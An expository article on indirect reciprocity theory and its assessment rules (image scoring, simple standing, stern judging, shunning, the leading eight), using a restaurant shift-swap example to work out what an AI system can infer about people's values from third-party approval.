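# Learning values from third-party approval using indirect reciprocity theory

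## Approval of what others do as evidence about values

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which someone who helps a stranger gains a good reputation, and third parties later help that person because of it. The theory of indirect reciprocity, a branch of evolutionary game theory, studies the rules onlookers use to assign reputations based on the acts they see. These rules matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system can try to learn what people value by watching them approve or disapprove of how others treat one another, and what it can learn depends on how those people decide what to approve of.

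Suppose Ann and Bob work in a restaurant. Bob asks Ann to take over his night shift, Ann refuses, and a colleague who overhears them tells Ann she did the right thing. An AI system that draws up the rota observes the exchange. It could conclude that refusing a swap is fine in this workplace, or that the colleague approved because Bob keeps dropping shifts and never covers for anyone. These explanations predict different reactions the next day, when Ann refuses Carla, who covers for everybody. If refusing is fine in general, nobody will mind. But if the colleague approved because of Bob's record, the same colleague will think badly of Ann for refusing Carla, and a system that concluded refusing is fine will have learned something false about the people it works for.

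Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, presented a similar scene to 200 people in Japan. In one version, the worker who wanted cover was diligent and always willing to step in for others. In another, the worker often skipped the night shift for selfish reasons. Participants rated the colleague, who either agreed or refused to cover. Combining the two responses with the two kinds of worker gives the same four cases that the theory uses.

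### The donation game and the rules of assessment

Game theorists reduce such scenes to the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. If c is 1 and b is 3, helping leaves the donor 1 poorer and the pair 2 richer. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) presents the version in which each player both gives and receives. If both help, each earns b − c, and if both refuse, each earns nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other player gains b. Each player therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both helped than if both refused.

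If Ann helps Bob and they never meet again, Bob cannot repay her, but someone else can if they learn what she did. An observer sees what Ann, the donor, does and approves or disapproves. That judgment sets her reputation, which the next person who meets her can consult before deciding whether to help her. Most models allow only two reputations, good and bad.

In indirect reciprocity, an assessment rule determines how an observer judges a donor from what the observer sees, and an action rule determines whom the donor helps. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) writes the assessment rule as R(X, Y, A), the probability that the donor ends up with a good reputation, where X is the donor's reputation before the act, Y is the recipient's reputation and A is the act. It writes the action rule as S(X, Y). The most common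 action rule is the discriminator's, which is to help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one.

The economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986 that people lose their good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone who has already lost it. A year later, the biologist Richard Alexander interpreted moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity, in which everyone keeps assessing everyone else. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that people who keep changing partners can still sustain cooperation if cheating one of them brings sanctions from the rest. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated 100 players in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player had a public score that rose by one when they helped and fell by one when they refused, whoever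 the recipient was.

That last clause makes theirs a first-order rule, meaning that the verdict depends only on the donor's action. Under a second-order rule it also depends on the recipient's reputation, and under a third-order rule on the donor's own earlier reputation as well. A first-order rule assigns one of two verdicts to each of two cases, help and refusal, so there are four such rules. A second-order rule covers four cases, which makes 16 rules, and a third-order rule covers eight, which makes 256. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, combines those 256 with the 16 possible action rules to get 4,096 strategies, and remarks that most of them are nonsensical. One third-order rule that does make sense is the one Glynatsi and colleagues list as "standing", under which a donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps the reputation they had, good or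 bad.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) describes four rules as the most common in the field. None of these rules uses the donor's earlier reputation.

| Assessment rule | Help a good recipient | Refuse a good recipient | Help a bad recipient | Refuse a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
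| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under all four rules, observers approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, so the first two columns are identical. The rules differ only over bad recipients, where two cases with two possible verdicts each give four combinations, one for each rule. The last column, refusing a bad recipient, is contested in much of the theory. Game theorists call such a refusal "justified defection", and whether cooperation lasts depends a lot on whether observers excuse it.

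All four rules condemn refusing a good recipient, so an observer who follows one of them and approves of Ann's refusal must hold a low opinion of Bob. If the AI system infers this about its colleague, it is assuming that the colleague uses one of these four rules. Of the 16 possible second-order rules, four others approve of refusing good and bad recipients alike, which is what "refusing is fine" describes. Theorists mostly pass over them because they cannot keep cooperation going, but a system new to a workplace has no guarantee that its colleagues' habits about shift swaps keep cooperation going.

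Bob's reputation may also differ between observers. Under public assessment, all observers share one opinion of each agent. Sigmund explains that models justify this by assuming that a single player watches each interaction and everyone else adopts that player's assessment. Under private assessment, each observer keeps a separate list of reputations, and the lists can differ. Kessinger and colleagues study an intermediate case, "gossip groups" whose members agree among themselves but not necessarily with other groups. Two colleagues may both follow stern judging and still disagree about Ann because only one of them likes Bob. A learner that assumes Bob has a single shared reputation will then wrongly infer that they follow different rules.

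### Other ways of learning from people

The most familiar way to teach an AI system what people want is to have a person or a program score the system's own answers or actions, then train it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes this method, reinforcement learning, as learning by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A system trained this way on shift swaps would itself have to refuse Bob a swap and see how people reacted.

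Even then, it could use the feedback in more than one way. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), human participants accepted or rejected unequal offers and got feedback from a "Teacher". The researchers compared a model that learns what feedback each action tends to get for each type of offer with a model that infers the Teacher's underlying attitudes to inequality, represented as parameters for "guilt" and "envy". The first kind of learner learns only what to do in each situation, while the second can apply the attitudes it inferred to offers it has never seen. A system that watches Ann faces the same choice, but it gets no feedback of its own.

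Imitation doesn't use feedback. An imitator that watches Ann refuse Bob learns to refuse Bob, even if everyone else in the kitchen is appalled. Imitation is therefore safe only where the people being copied behave well, and Gabriel points out that somebody then has to decide who the moral expert is. Researchers can test whether a model is copying behavior or learning from others' approval or disapproval. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden rule, where a newcomer sees what everyone does and who gets publicly sanctioned for it. They took eight rules that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and made all the other agents perform an extra, irrelevant behavior that nobody sanctioned. The model never mistook that behavior for the rule, though its performance slipped on two of the eight.

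Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than copying. The learner assumes that the person it watches is acting well by their own standards, and infers the goals that would explain the behavior. From Ann's refusal, it might infer that she values a free evening more than Bob's gratitude. The colleague's approval is instead evidence about the colleague and, if many colleagues react the same way, about what people in the restaurant expect of one another. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a learner can also treat the approval itself as an act and infer what goals would lead someone to give it. Gabriel's broader objection, that people can be mistaken and so what they do or believe does not settle what is right, applies to all these methods, including learning from approval.

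When the judged agent is not the learner, the sanction hurts someone else. In the community that Li and colleagues built, the newcomer's reward is its score on its own task minus a penalty whenever the community sanctions it. The newcomer can see sanctions on other agents, but these never enter its reward, so it has to work out for itself that they matter. The language models they tested were not good at this. Their beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

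A learner that only watches others also cannot experiment. Suppose every donor is a discriminator who shares the observers' opinion of everybody, and donors err only by failing to give help they meant to give, which is how Kessinger and colleagues model mistakes in action. Then nobody ever helps a bad recipient. Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge such help, so the learner can never tell from watching which one people use. A learner that could act could help a bad recipient and see whether people approve, though they may not judge a machine by the rule they apply to each other.

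However, watching people judge each other's actions takes little effort and does no harm. The system can collect thousands of verdicts without annoying anyone, including verdicts on acts nobody would want it to try itself.

### When a verdict is informative, and when it is manipulable

How far a system can rely on third-party approval comes down to two questions. When is a verdict informative, and when is it manipulable?

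A verdict is informative about some question if it was more likely under one answer than under another, given everything else the learner knows. For two candidate assessment rules, Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | rule 1, case) ÷ P(verdict | rule 2, case)

where "case" means the act and the recipient's reputation. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds stay where they were. Approval for helping a good recipient is like that for any pair of rules in the table: it is just what the learner should expect under all of them. It may still be informative about something else, such as whether these people care about helping at all. So "informative" always needs an object, and it depends on what the learner can see. If the system knows nothing about Bob, approval of Ann's refusal leaves it with the two readings it started with.

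The learner also doesn't know the observer's motives. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) told 358 people about invented societies in which an authority caught someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and punished it harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants who believed the authority cared about justice took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong. They drew that conclusion much less when the authority was described as not particularly concerned with justice. Participants who already thought the act harmless took the punishment as a sign of bias against the person punished. The experiment concerned authorities with the power to punish, and a bystander's approval may work somewhat differently. Still, the colleague who approved of Ann could be her friend, and a learner that ignores this possibility will mistake one person's loyalty for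 a value shared by the whole restaurant.

A verdict is manipulable if someone who gains from it can bring it about by giving up less than they gain, without changing the observers' values and without the learner being able to detect the manipulation. The manipulator might be the donor, an observer who praises what they privately dislike, or an outsider who wants the AI system to learn something convenient. Nowak and Sigmund wrote early on that indirect reciprocity needs rather sophisticated players and is therefore likely to be affected by deception and manipulation, but they left both out of their models for simplicity. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, criticize later models for treating gossip as if it were as reliable as seeing the act. They note that people may discount what they hear if they suspect the speaker of trying to influence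 them.

Suppose Bob is a conscientious colleague, but Ann spends the week before his request telling everyone that he is lazy. If her colleagues believe her and follow simple standing or stern judging, they will approve of her refusal instead of disapproving, because both norms approve of refusing someone with a bad reputation. The rumor doesn't help her under image scoring, which ignores Bob's reputation, or under shunning, which treats refusing a bad recipient as just as bad as refusing a good one.

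## How assessment rules sustain or undermine cooperation

Under image scoring, unlike simple standing or stern judging, Ann gains nothing from her rumor. But image scoring also gives people a reason to stop distinguishing between good and bad recipients, and once they stop, cooperation breaks down.

A learner needs to know whether this will happen, because people may change their behavior while the learner is still collecting verdicts, and the same kind of verdict can then come to mean something else. Suppose observers follow stern judging and never make mistakes. While everyone has a good reputation and helps, all approval is approval of helping. If people then stop helping, observers will still approve of those who refuse bad recipients and disapprove of those who refuse good ones. If h is the share of people with a good reputation, the share who earn approval in the next round is 1 − h,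 so the share is stable only when h is one half. At that point half the group has a good reputation although nobody helps. A system that only counted approvals would conclude that people's values had changed, even though the observers' rule had stayed the same.

Game theorists call a way of behaving evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone follows it, the few who behave differently earn less. "Evolution" can mean that people copy others who are doing better. Most of the models below hold the assessment rule fixed and test whether a donor would gain by acting differently. Glynatsi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a few newcomers cannot change an opinion that everyone else shares. A "stable" assessment rule therefore gives donors no reason to change how they act, but observers may or may not keep judging by it.

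### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose everyone is a discriminator, assessment is public, and observers ignore the donor's own earlier reputation. In each round Ann is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Her reputation lasts until her next turn as a donor, when a new verdict replaces it. Before then, she will be a recipient once on average. Each time, she receives b if her reputation is good and nothing if it is bad. A good reputation is therefore worth exactly b more than a bad one. Glynatsi and colleagues get the same result by comparing long-run payoffs.

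Now let μ be the probability that a verdict comes out wrong and everyone adopts the wrong reputation. If Ann helps a good recipient, she gets a good reputation with probability 1 − μ. If she refuses, she gets one with probability μ. Helping raises her chances by the difference, 1 − 2μ, and costs her c, so it pays when

(1 − 2μ)b > c

With b = 5 and c = 1, this holds as long as μ is below 0.4. If one verdict in ten is wrong, helping brings Ann 0.8 × 5 = 4 in expected future help, a net gain of 3. If 45% of verdicts are wrong, helping brings her only 0.5, which is less than c, so she does better to refuse.

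In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) call 1 − 2μ the "social resolution", a measure of how well a population can tell good from bad. They write it as q, so the condition becomes q > c/b. Nowak and Sigmund had earlier derived an inequality of the same form, but their q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Their model also requires enough rounds for a reputation to become worthwhile, on average more than (bq + c)/(bq − c). If donors know half of the scores (q = 0.5), b is 5 and c is 1, that is about 2.3 rounds.

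Both conditions assume that other people already reward a good reputation. If nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, and Ann should refuse to help no matter what observers think of her. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that universal refusal is stable under every assessment rule they examined, so a group can have an excellent assessment rule and still not cooperate.

They also allowed donors to harm a bad recipient, at some loss to themselves, instead of refusing to help. This can sustain cooperation when observers make too many mistakes for refusal alone to work, but it seldom gives the group the highest payoff. In their example, helping gives the recipient b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the donor, while punishing takes 0.5 from the punisher and 2 from the target. Refusing to help bad recipients is best for the group as long as fewer than 25% of verdicts are wrong. Punishing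 them is best only between 25% and about 29%, and beyond that the group does best if nobody helps at all. If punishment takes 2.5 from the target instead of 2, it is not best at any error rate.

### Why image scoring fails

Discriminators last only if they also have a reason to refuse bad recipients. The improvement in reputation from helping, multiplied by b, must be greater than c when the recipient is good and less than c when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring, observers ignore who the recipient is, so the improvement is 1 − 2μ in both cases and the two requirements can't both hold. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.1, Ann saves 1 each time she refuses a bad recipient but loses 4 in future help, which leaves her 3 worse off than a colleague who helps everyone.

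So people start to help everyone. As they do, a bad reputation matters less and less, until someone who never helps can receive 5 from each donor and give nothing. Nowak and Sigmund saw this in their simulations. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced the discriminators, and defectors returned, in an endless cycle. When Nowak and Sigmund left out unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

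Mistakes make the problem worse. When all the helpers and discriminators in a group have good reputations, both types behave identically and earn the same, so helpers can spread only by chance. Mistakes give some recipients bad reputations, and discriminators then damage their own reputations by refusing to help them. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity when mistakes are included, but a standing strategy, which excuses justified refusal, can. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (2020) calls the problem the "scoring dilemma" and gives justified refusal as one way out of it.

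The repair works because refusing no longer harms Ann. The table shows the results of the same test for all four rules, with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.1. A positive number means a donor gains by helping.

| Assessment rule | Net gain from helping a good recipient | Net gain from helping a bad recipient | Are discriminators stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +3 | +3 | No |
| Simple standing | +3 | −1 | Yes |
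| Stern judging | +3 | −5 | Yes |
| Shunning | +3 | −1 | Yes |

Under simple standing, Ann gets a good reputation whether she helps a bad recipient or refuses, so she does better by refusing. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient lowers her payoff by 1 and also loses her 4 in future help. Shunning passes the test too. Observers disapprove of whatever she does with a bad recipient, so she again does better by refusing. A learner may therefore encounter a group in which shunning persists even though it produces little cooperation.

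### How many people keep a good reputation

If, as before, everyone is a discriminator and assessment is public, the four rules lead to very different numbers of people with good reputations. The results change considerably when observers hold private opinions.

Discriminators help recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. Under stern judging and simple standing, both actions earn approval, so a discriminator gets a bad reputation only when a verdict is wrong. If a fraction μ of verdicts are wrong, the long-run share of discriminators with a good reputation is 1 − μ, or 90% when μ is 10%.

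Under image scoring and shunning, a correct verdict is approval if the donor met a good recipient and disapproval if the donor met a bad one. Donors in effect catch the reputation of whoever they meet. If h is the share of people with a good reputation, the share after the next round of verdicts is

h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ

In the long run this has to equal h, which gives 2μh = μ and so h = 1/2. As long as there are some mistakes, half the group ends up with a bad reputation, though this takes longer when mistakes are rarer. If one verdict in a hundred is wrong and everyone starts with a good reputation, about 75% still have one after 34 verdicts each. A learner that arrives early will see almost universal approval under all four rules.

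Now suppose that donors who mean to help sometimes fail, with probability e, and that observers treat the failure as a refusal. The same calculation gives a long-run share of

(1 − μ) ÷ [1 + e(1 − 2μ)] under stern judging and simple standing, and

μ ÷ [2μ + e(1 − 2μ)] under image scoring and shunning.

If one verdict in ten is wrong (μ = 0.1) and one attempt to help in ten fails (e = 0.1), 83% of the population has a good reputation under stern judging and simple standing, compared with 36% under image scoring and shunning. If only one verdict in a hundred is wrong and e stays at 0.1, the gap widens to 90% and 8%. Under image scoring and shunning, failed help keeps adding bad reputations, which spread from recipient to donor, and more accurate observers assign fewer good reputations by mistake.

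The figures for image scoring hold only while people keep helping selectively based on reputation, which they have reason to stop doing. Under shunning they have no such reason, so most of the group can remain in bad repute, even if they have never refused anyone they thought deserved help.

### The leading eight

In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) looked for every rule that avoids both problems. They checked which of the 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules were evolutionarily stable. Only eight, known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high even when donors sometimes failed to help and reports of what they did were sometimes wrong.

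*Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (Murase, Kim and Baek, 2021) describes how a computer can do this check. For each combination, the program calculates the long-run share of each reputation when everyone follows the rules, and from that how often people help. It discards combinations with too little help. For the rest, it introduces a few people with a different action rule and calculates whether they earn more. With two reputations there are 15 alternative action rules, and a combination passes only if all 15 earn less.

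The leading eight agree on these points:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | What the donor does | Verdict on helping | Verdict on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Either | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the verdicts | Either | Either |

Three verdicts are left open, and each can be good or bad, which gives eight rules. When both people have bad reputations, the donor helps only if helping earns a good reputation and refusing does not. Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order rules among the eight. Image scoring and shunning fail because a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient does not earn a good reputation under either rule.

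*The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) describes successful rules as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Under these rules, good people help each other. Anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation, and others can then refuse to help them without being blamed. A person with a bad reputation can apologize by helping someone good, and one such act restores their reputation. Murase and colleagues note that without justified refusal, the rule is essentially image scoring, and bad reputations pile up because everyone who refuses to help a bad person gets one too.

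Some verdicts are left open because the situations they cover are rare. When the error rate μ is small, the share of people with bad reputations is on the order of μ, so two of them meet with probability on the order of μ². How observers would judge such a meeting hardly affects anyone's payoff, so selection on these verdicts is weak. A learner also rarely sees them.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) describes a "secondary sixteen" rules that, like the eight, sustain full cooperation when b is more than twice c and mistakes are rare. Under these rules, a donor with a bad reputation refuses a good recipient and gets a good reputation anyway, which makes a good reputation less valuable. Someone with a good reputation gains b as a recipient but loses c on their next turn as a donor, while someone with a bad reputation loses nothing and still regains a good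 one. The advantage of a good reputation is therefore b − c, and helping is worthwhile only if b − c > c.

The secondary sixteen undermine an inference that looked safe for a learner under the four common rules. If the colleague who approved of Ann's refusal follows one of the sixteen, the colleague may think well of Bob and badly of Ann. In that case, the colleague approved because Ann did what someone with a bad reputation is supposed to do under that rule.

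Murase and Hilbe also let an interaction change the recipient's reputation. Observers may feel sorry for someone a donor has turned away, or assume that the person deserved it. Some rules of this kind help a population recover from mistakes faster. But rules that correct mistakes quickly need a larger benefit from cooperation to remain stable.

With a third label, "neutral", Murase and colleagues searched about 33 billion combinations and found 2,067,861 that were stable and highly cooperative at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tried from 1.1 to 10. All of these punished defectors and gave them a way to recover. But under some, recovery took several steps, or a donor who refused a bad recipient lost some standing. So cooperation doesn't always require observers to excuse justified refusal completely.

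Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three in which each person decides whether to contribute to a shared pot, which then grows and is split equally. The 128 most robust combinations followed a principle they summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good player contributes when both of the others are good and withholds when exactly one is bad. In pairs, the same principle gives the leading eight. A given rule in pairs leads to the same long-run share of good reputations wherever the group starts. In groups of three, however, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point, so almost everyone ends up bad if too few people are good at the start. Two communities with the same rule can therefore reach opposite verdicts because of their histories.

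### Stability when mistakes are common

Early work on the leading eight mostly dealt with rare mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for any error rate under public assessment. Besides wrong verdicts and failed help, they included a chance, here written d, that observers mistake a refusal for help. People who refuse have an obvious incentive to encourage that mistake. For both simple standing and stern judging, discriminators are stable if and only if

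b/c > 1 ÷ [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)]

Each kind of mistake weakens the link between what donors do and how others treat them. To sustain cooperation, the benefit must be at least about 1.54 times the cost if all three probabilities are 0.1, and about 2.6 times if all three are 0.2. With b = 5 and c = 1, the benefit is five times the cost, so cooperation is sustained in both cases.

The two rules have the same threshold, which is surprising because stern judging did better than simple standing in many earlier simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it did better because people who deviate lose more under it. When they averaged over all 15 alternative action rules, deviators fell further behind the rest of the group under stern judging than under simple standing. One reason, shown in the table of net gains, is that a donor who helps a bad recipient loses 5 under stern judging but only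 1 under simple standing.

A third-order rule called "staying" tolerates the most mistakes. It matches simple standing except that a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever they do. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, which makes a good one more valuable. If μ is 0.1 and there are no other mistakes, solving their equations gives a good reputation a value of about 1.10b instead of b. The benefit then has to be only 1.14 times the cost, compared with 1.25 times under simple standing and stern judging.

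Lee and colleagues treated help and reputation as matters of degree. They started from a group in which everyone helps fully and has a perfect reputation, and asked whether someone could gain by giving slightly less. Under the leading eight, this depends on how sharply a donor's reputation falls when they give less, and how sharply others cut their help in response. If giving 10% less lowers a donor's reputation by only 5%, and others reduce their help in proportion to reputation, then b has to be more than twice c. Observers who are reluctant to criticize small lapses therefore make cooperation harder to sustain.

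These results leave open whether observers will keep using the rule. Kessinger and colleagues modeled two groups with different assessment rules competing for members. Everyone was a discriminator, and people tended to move to the group with the higher payoff. Usually one group took over once it passed a critical size. Stern judging was the strongest competitor of the four common rules and could win even when it started in the minority. It did better still when people mostly dealt with members of their own group. However, people in the model adopt a way of judging because it brings a higher payoff, and real people may well hold on to their moral judgments for other reasons.

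### When simpler rules are enough

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search covered rules with two reputations and fixed verdicts. Outside those limits, a first-order rule can sometimes sustain cooperation.

If observers forgive some refusals at random, a discriminator can refuse a bad recipient without lowering its own payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues analyze generous scoring, a first-order rule under which helping is always good and refusing is good with probability 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], where b is the benefit of help, c is its cost to the donor and μ is the probability of a wrong verdict. With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.1, observers forgive 75% of refusals. After allowing for wrong verdicts, a donor who helps ends up good 90% of the time and one who refuses 70% of the time. The difference of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 in future help, which equals the cost of helping, so donors earn the same whether they help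 or refuse.

If everyone is a discriminator, the long-run share of good reputations solves h = 0.9h + 0.7(1 − h), which gives 87.5%. That is nearly as high as the 90% under stern judging, even though this rule ignores the recipient. But people neither gain nor lose by changing their behavior, so those who always refuse can become more common by chance, and nothing drives them out. The forgiveness also has to be tuned to the costs and benefits, which real observers are unlikely to know precisely.

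Donors can also make up for a crude assessment rule by considering their own scores. In some of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, observers used image scoring with many possible scores. Donors helped if the recipient's score was high enough or their own score was too low. They helped in 70% of interactions when everyone knew all the scores and in 80% when only some people observed each interaction. When donors considered only their own scores, they helped less than 0.1% of the time.

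Even plain image scoring can sustain cooperation for a while. In Nowak and Sigmund's model without errors, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out if there are enough discriminators. With b = 5, c = 1, known scores and an average of ten rounds, discriminators need to make up about a quarter of the group. Above that level, discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same, so their numbers drift by chance. Cooperation in a workplace that uses image scoring could therefore last for years and then collapse because too few discriminators were left, even if nobody had changed how they judge others.

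## What a learner can infer from a verdict under each rule

Suppose the AI system in the restaurant overhears a colleague praising Ann. The praise might help the system work out whether she took Bob's shift, whether she would cover for anybody who asked, or how people in this restaurant judge such things. How much it helps with each depends on the assessment rule. Figures below without a cited source are new calculations from the verdict table of the four common rules, and they hold only under the assumptions stated with them.

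### What the donor did

Suppose the system hears the verdict but did not see the act and knows nothing about the recipient. Suppose also that helping and refusing are equally common whoever the recipient is, that nobody makes mistakes, and that a share h of recipients have good reputations.

Mutual information measures how much a verdict reduces the learner's uncertainty about the act, averaged over the verdicts it might hear. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the probability that Ann helped is p, the uncertainty is

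H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the learner is certain.

Before the verdict, the learner has one bit of uncertainty about whether Ann helped. Under image scoring, approval means that she helped, so the verdict removes all of the uncertainty. Under stern judging, approval means that she either helped a good recipient or refused a bad one. If 90% of recipients are good, there is a 90% chance that she helped. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the verdict provides 0.53 bits. In general, stern judging provides 1 − H(h) bits, where h is the fraction of recipients who are good.

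Simple standing and shunning both give H(h/2) − ½H(h), for opposite reasons. Under simple standing, disapproval proves that Ann refused, but approval doesn't show whether she helped. Under shunning, approval proves that she helped, but disapproval doesn't show whether she refused.

| Assessment rule | Bits, recipient unknown, 90% good | Bits, recipient unknown, 50% good | Bits, recipient known, 90% good | Bits, recipient known, 50% good |
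|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple standing | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Stern judging | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A learner that ignores reputations learns the least about the act from stern judging, the rule that did best in the competition Kessinger and colleagues modeled. If the learner knows the recipient's reputation, a stern judge's verdict identifies the act as reliably as an image scorer's. Verdicts under simple standing and shunning are less informative even then, because each rule gives the same verdict on both acts when the recipient is bad.

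Mutual information is symmetric, so the table also applies to a learner that sees the act and tries to predict the verdict. In a group of stern judges where half the recipients are bad, that learner would find no correlation between helping and approval. It might conclude that the judges don't care whether anyone helps, even though they have an opinion about every case. If only 10% of recipients are good, the verdict again carries 0.53 bits, but approval now indicates a 90% chance that the donor refused. A system that had learned to associate approval with helping in a group where most recipients were good would predict most verdicts here incorrectly.

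The assumption that helping and refusing are equally common matters a lot. If every donor is a discriminator who shares the observers' opinions and makes no mistakes, observers using stern judging or simple standing approve of every act, so their verdicts contain no information about what the donor did. Under image scoring and shunning, the learner can still infer the act with certainty, but there is less to learn. With 90% good recipients, discriminators help 90% of the time, and the learner's initial uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. A learner in a group where cooperation works well can therefore hear a lot of approval but learn very little from it.

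### Which rule the observers follow

A learner that sees the act and knows the recipient's reputation can try to identify the rule itself. Researchers already use this approach with artificial agents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists Bayesian hypothesis testing, which Cranefield and colleagues introduced, among the ways an agent can identify norms from its observations.

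The four common rules give different verdicts only when the recipient is bad, so a learner needs to see verdicts on both helping and refusing bad recipients to identify the rule. Verdicts on refusing them separate simple standing and stern judging from image scoring and shunning, but only verdicts on helping them distinguish simple standing from stern judging.

Suppose that 5% of verdicts are wrong, 5% of recipients are bad, and 5% of donors help everyone. All other donors are discriminators, and donors always do what they intend. The learner starts with even odds between two rules that disagree about a case. A correct verdict on that case is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely under the right rule as under the wrong one, so it brings the odds to 19 to 1. A second correct verdict brings them to 361 to 1. Occasionally one of the two verdicts is wrong and they cancel out, so the learner needs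 about 2.2 verdicts on the case, on average, to pass 99 to 1.

A learner waits much longer for informative interactions than it takes to reason about them. Discriminators refuse bad recipients in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of interactions, so it takes about 42 interactions to see two refusals. Only unconditional helpers help bad recipients, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of interactions, so seeing two cases takes about 800.

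These are averages, so the number of cases a learner sees will vary. After 800 interactions, the learner still has a 41% chance of having seen fewer than two cases of help to a bad recipient. To have a 90% chance of seeing two, it would have to watch roughly 1,550 interactions. If the restaurant has ten shift requests a week, even 800 requests would take more than a year and a half. *Reading the Room* (2026), which studies how language models learn a community's norms, warns that norms change too fast for a model to rely on what it learned in training. Some norms may also change before a learner has observed enough cases to infer them.

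The learner waits longer for the deciding case when people behave better. If the rates of wrong verdicts, bad recipients and unconditional helpers each fall from 5% to 1%, a single correct verdict on that case is enough to give odds of 99 to 1, but the case comes up only once in 10,000 interactions.

Errors speed up learning if donors can help by mistake as well as fail to help by mistake. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) allows both errors, but the model that Kessinger and colleagues use does not. If 5% of acts go wrong in either way, discriminators sometimes help a bad recipient by mistake, and the learner needs about 420 interactions instead of 800 to see two cases of help to a bad recipient.

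Third-order rules are much harder to identify, because the verdict may also depend on the donor's own reputation. If 5% of the unconditional helpers have a bad reputation, a bad donor helps a bad recipient once in 8,000 interactions, so a learner would need 16,000 interactions, on average, to see this twice.

Inferring prohibitions from behavior instead of verdicts would mislead the learner here. The survey that lists Bayesian hypothesis testing also describes methods that estimate how likely a prohibition is from how consistently people have complied with it. Discriminators refuse to help bad recipients under both simple standing and stern judging, so both groups would appear to forbid helping them. Only stern judges actually do, since under simple standing nobody would mind, and donors refuse only because helping would lower their own payoff.

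Mistakes about the recipient do more damage than wrong verdicts. Suppose the learner gets the reputation of 2% of recipients wrong, and everything else stays as in the example with 5% rates. Help to good recipients is so common that the few it mislabels outnumber the genuine cases of help to the bad:

- genuine cases: 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.245% of interactions
- mislabeled cases: 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of interactions

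About 89% of the cases that the learner records as "helped a bad recipient" are actually help to a good one, which earns approval under every rule. Even if the observers are stern judges, the learner will see approval in about 85% of these cases and will confidently pick simple standing. A learner that knows its own error rate can correct for this, but each case is then weak evidence, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes roughly 3,000 to 4,000 interactions. Refusals of bad recipients don't have this problem, because nobody in this group refuses a good recipient, so no mislabeled cases get mixed in.

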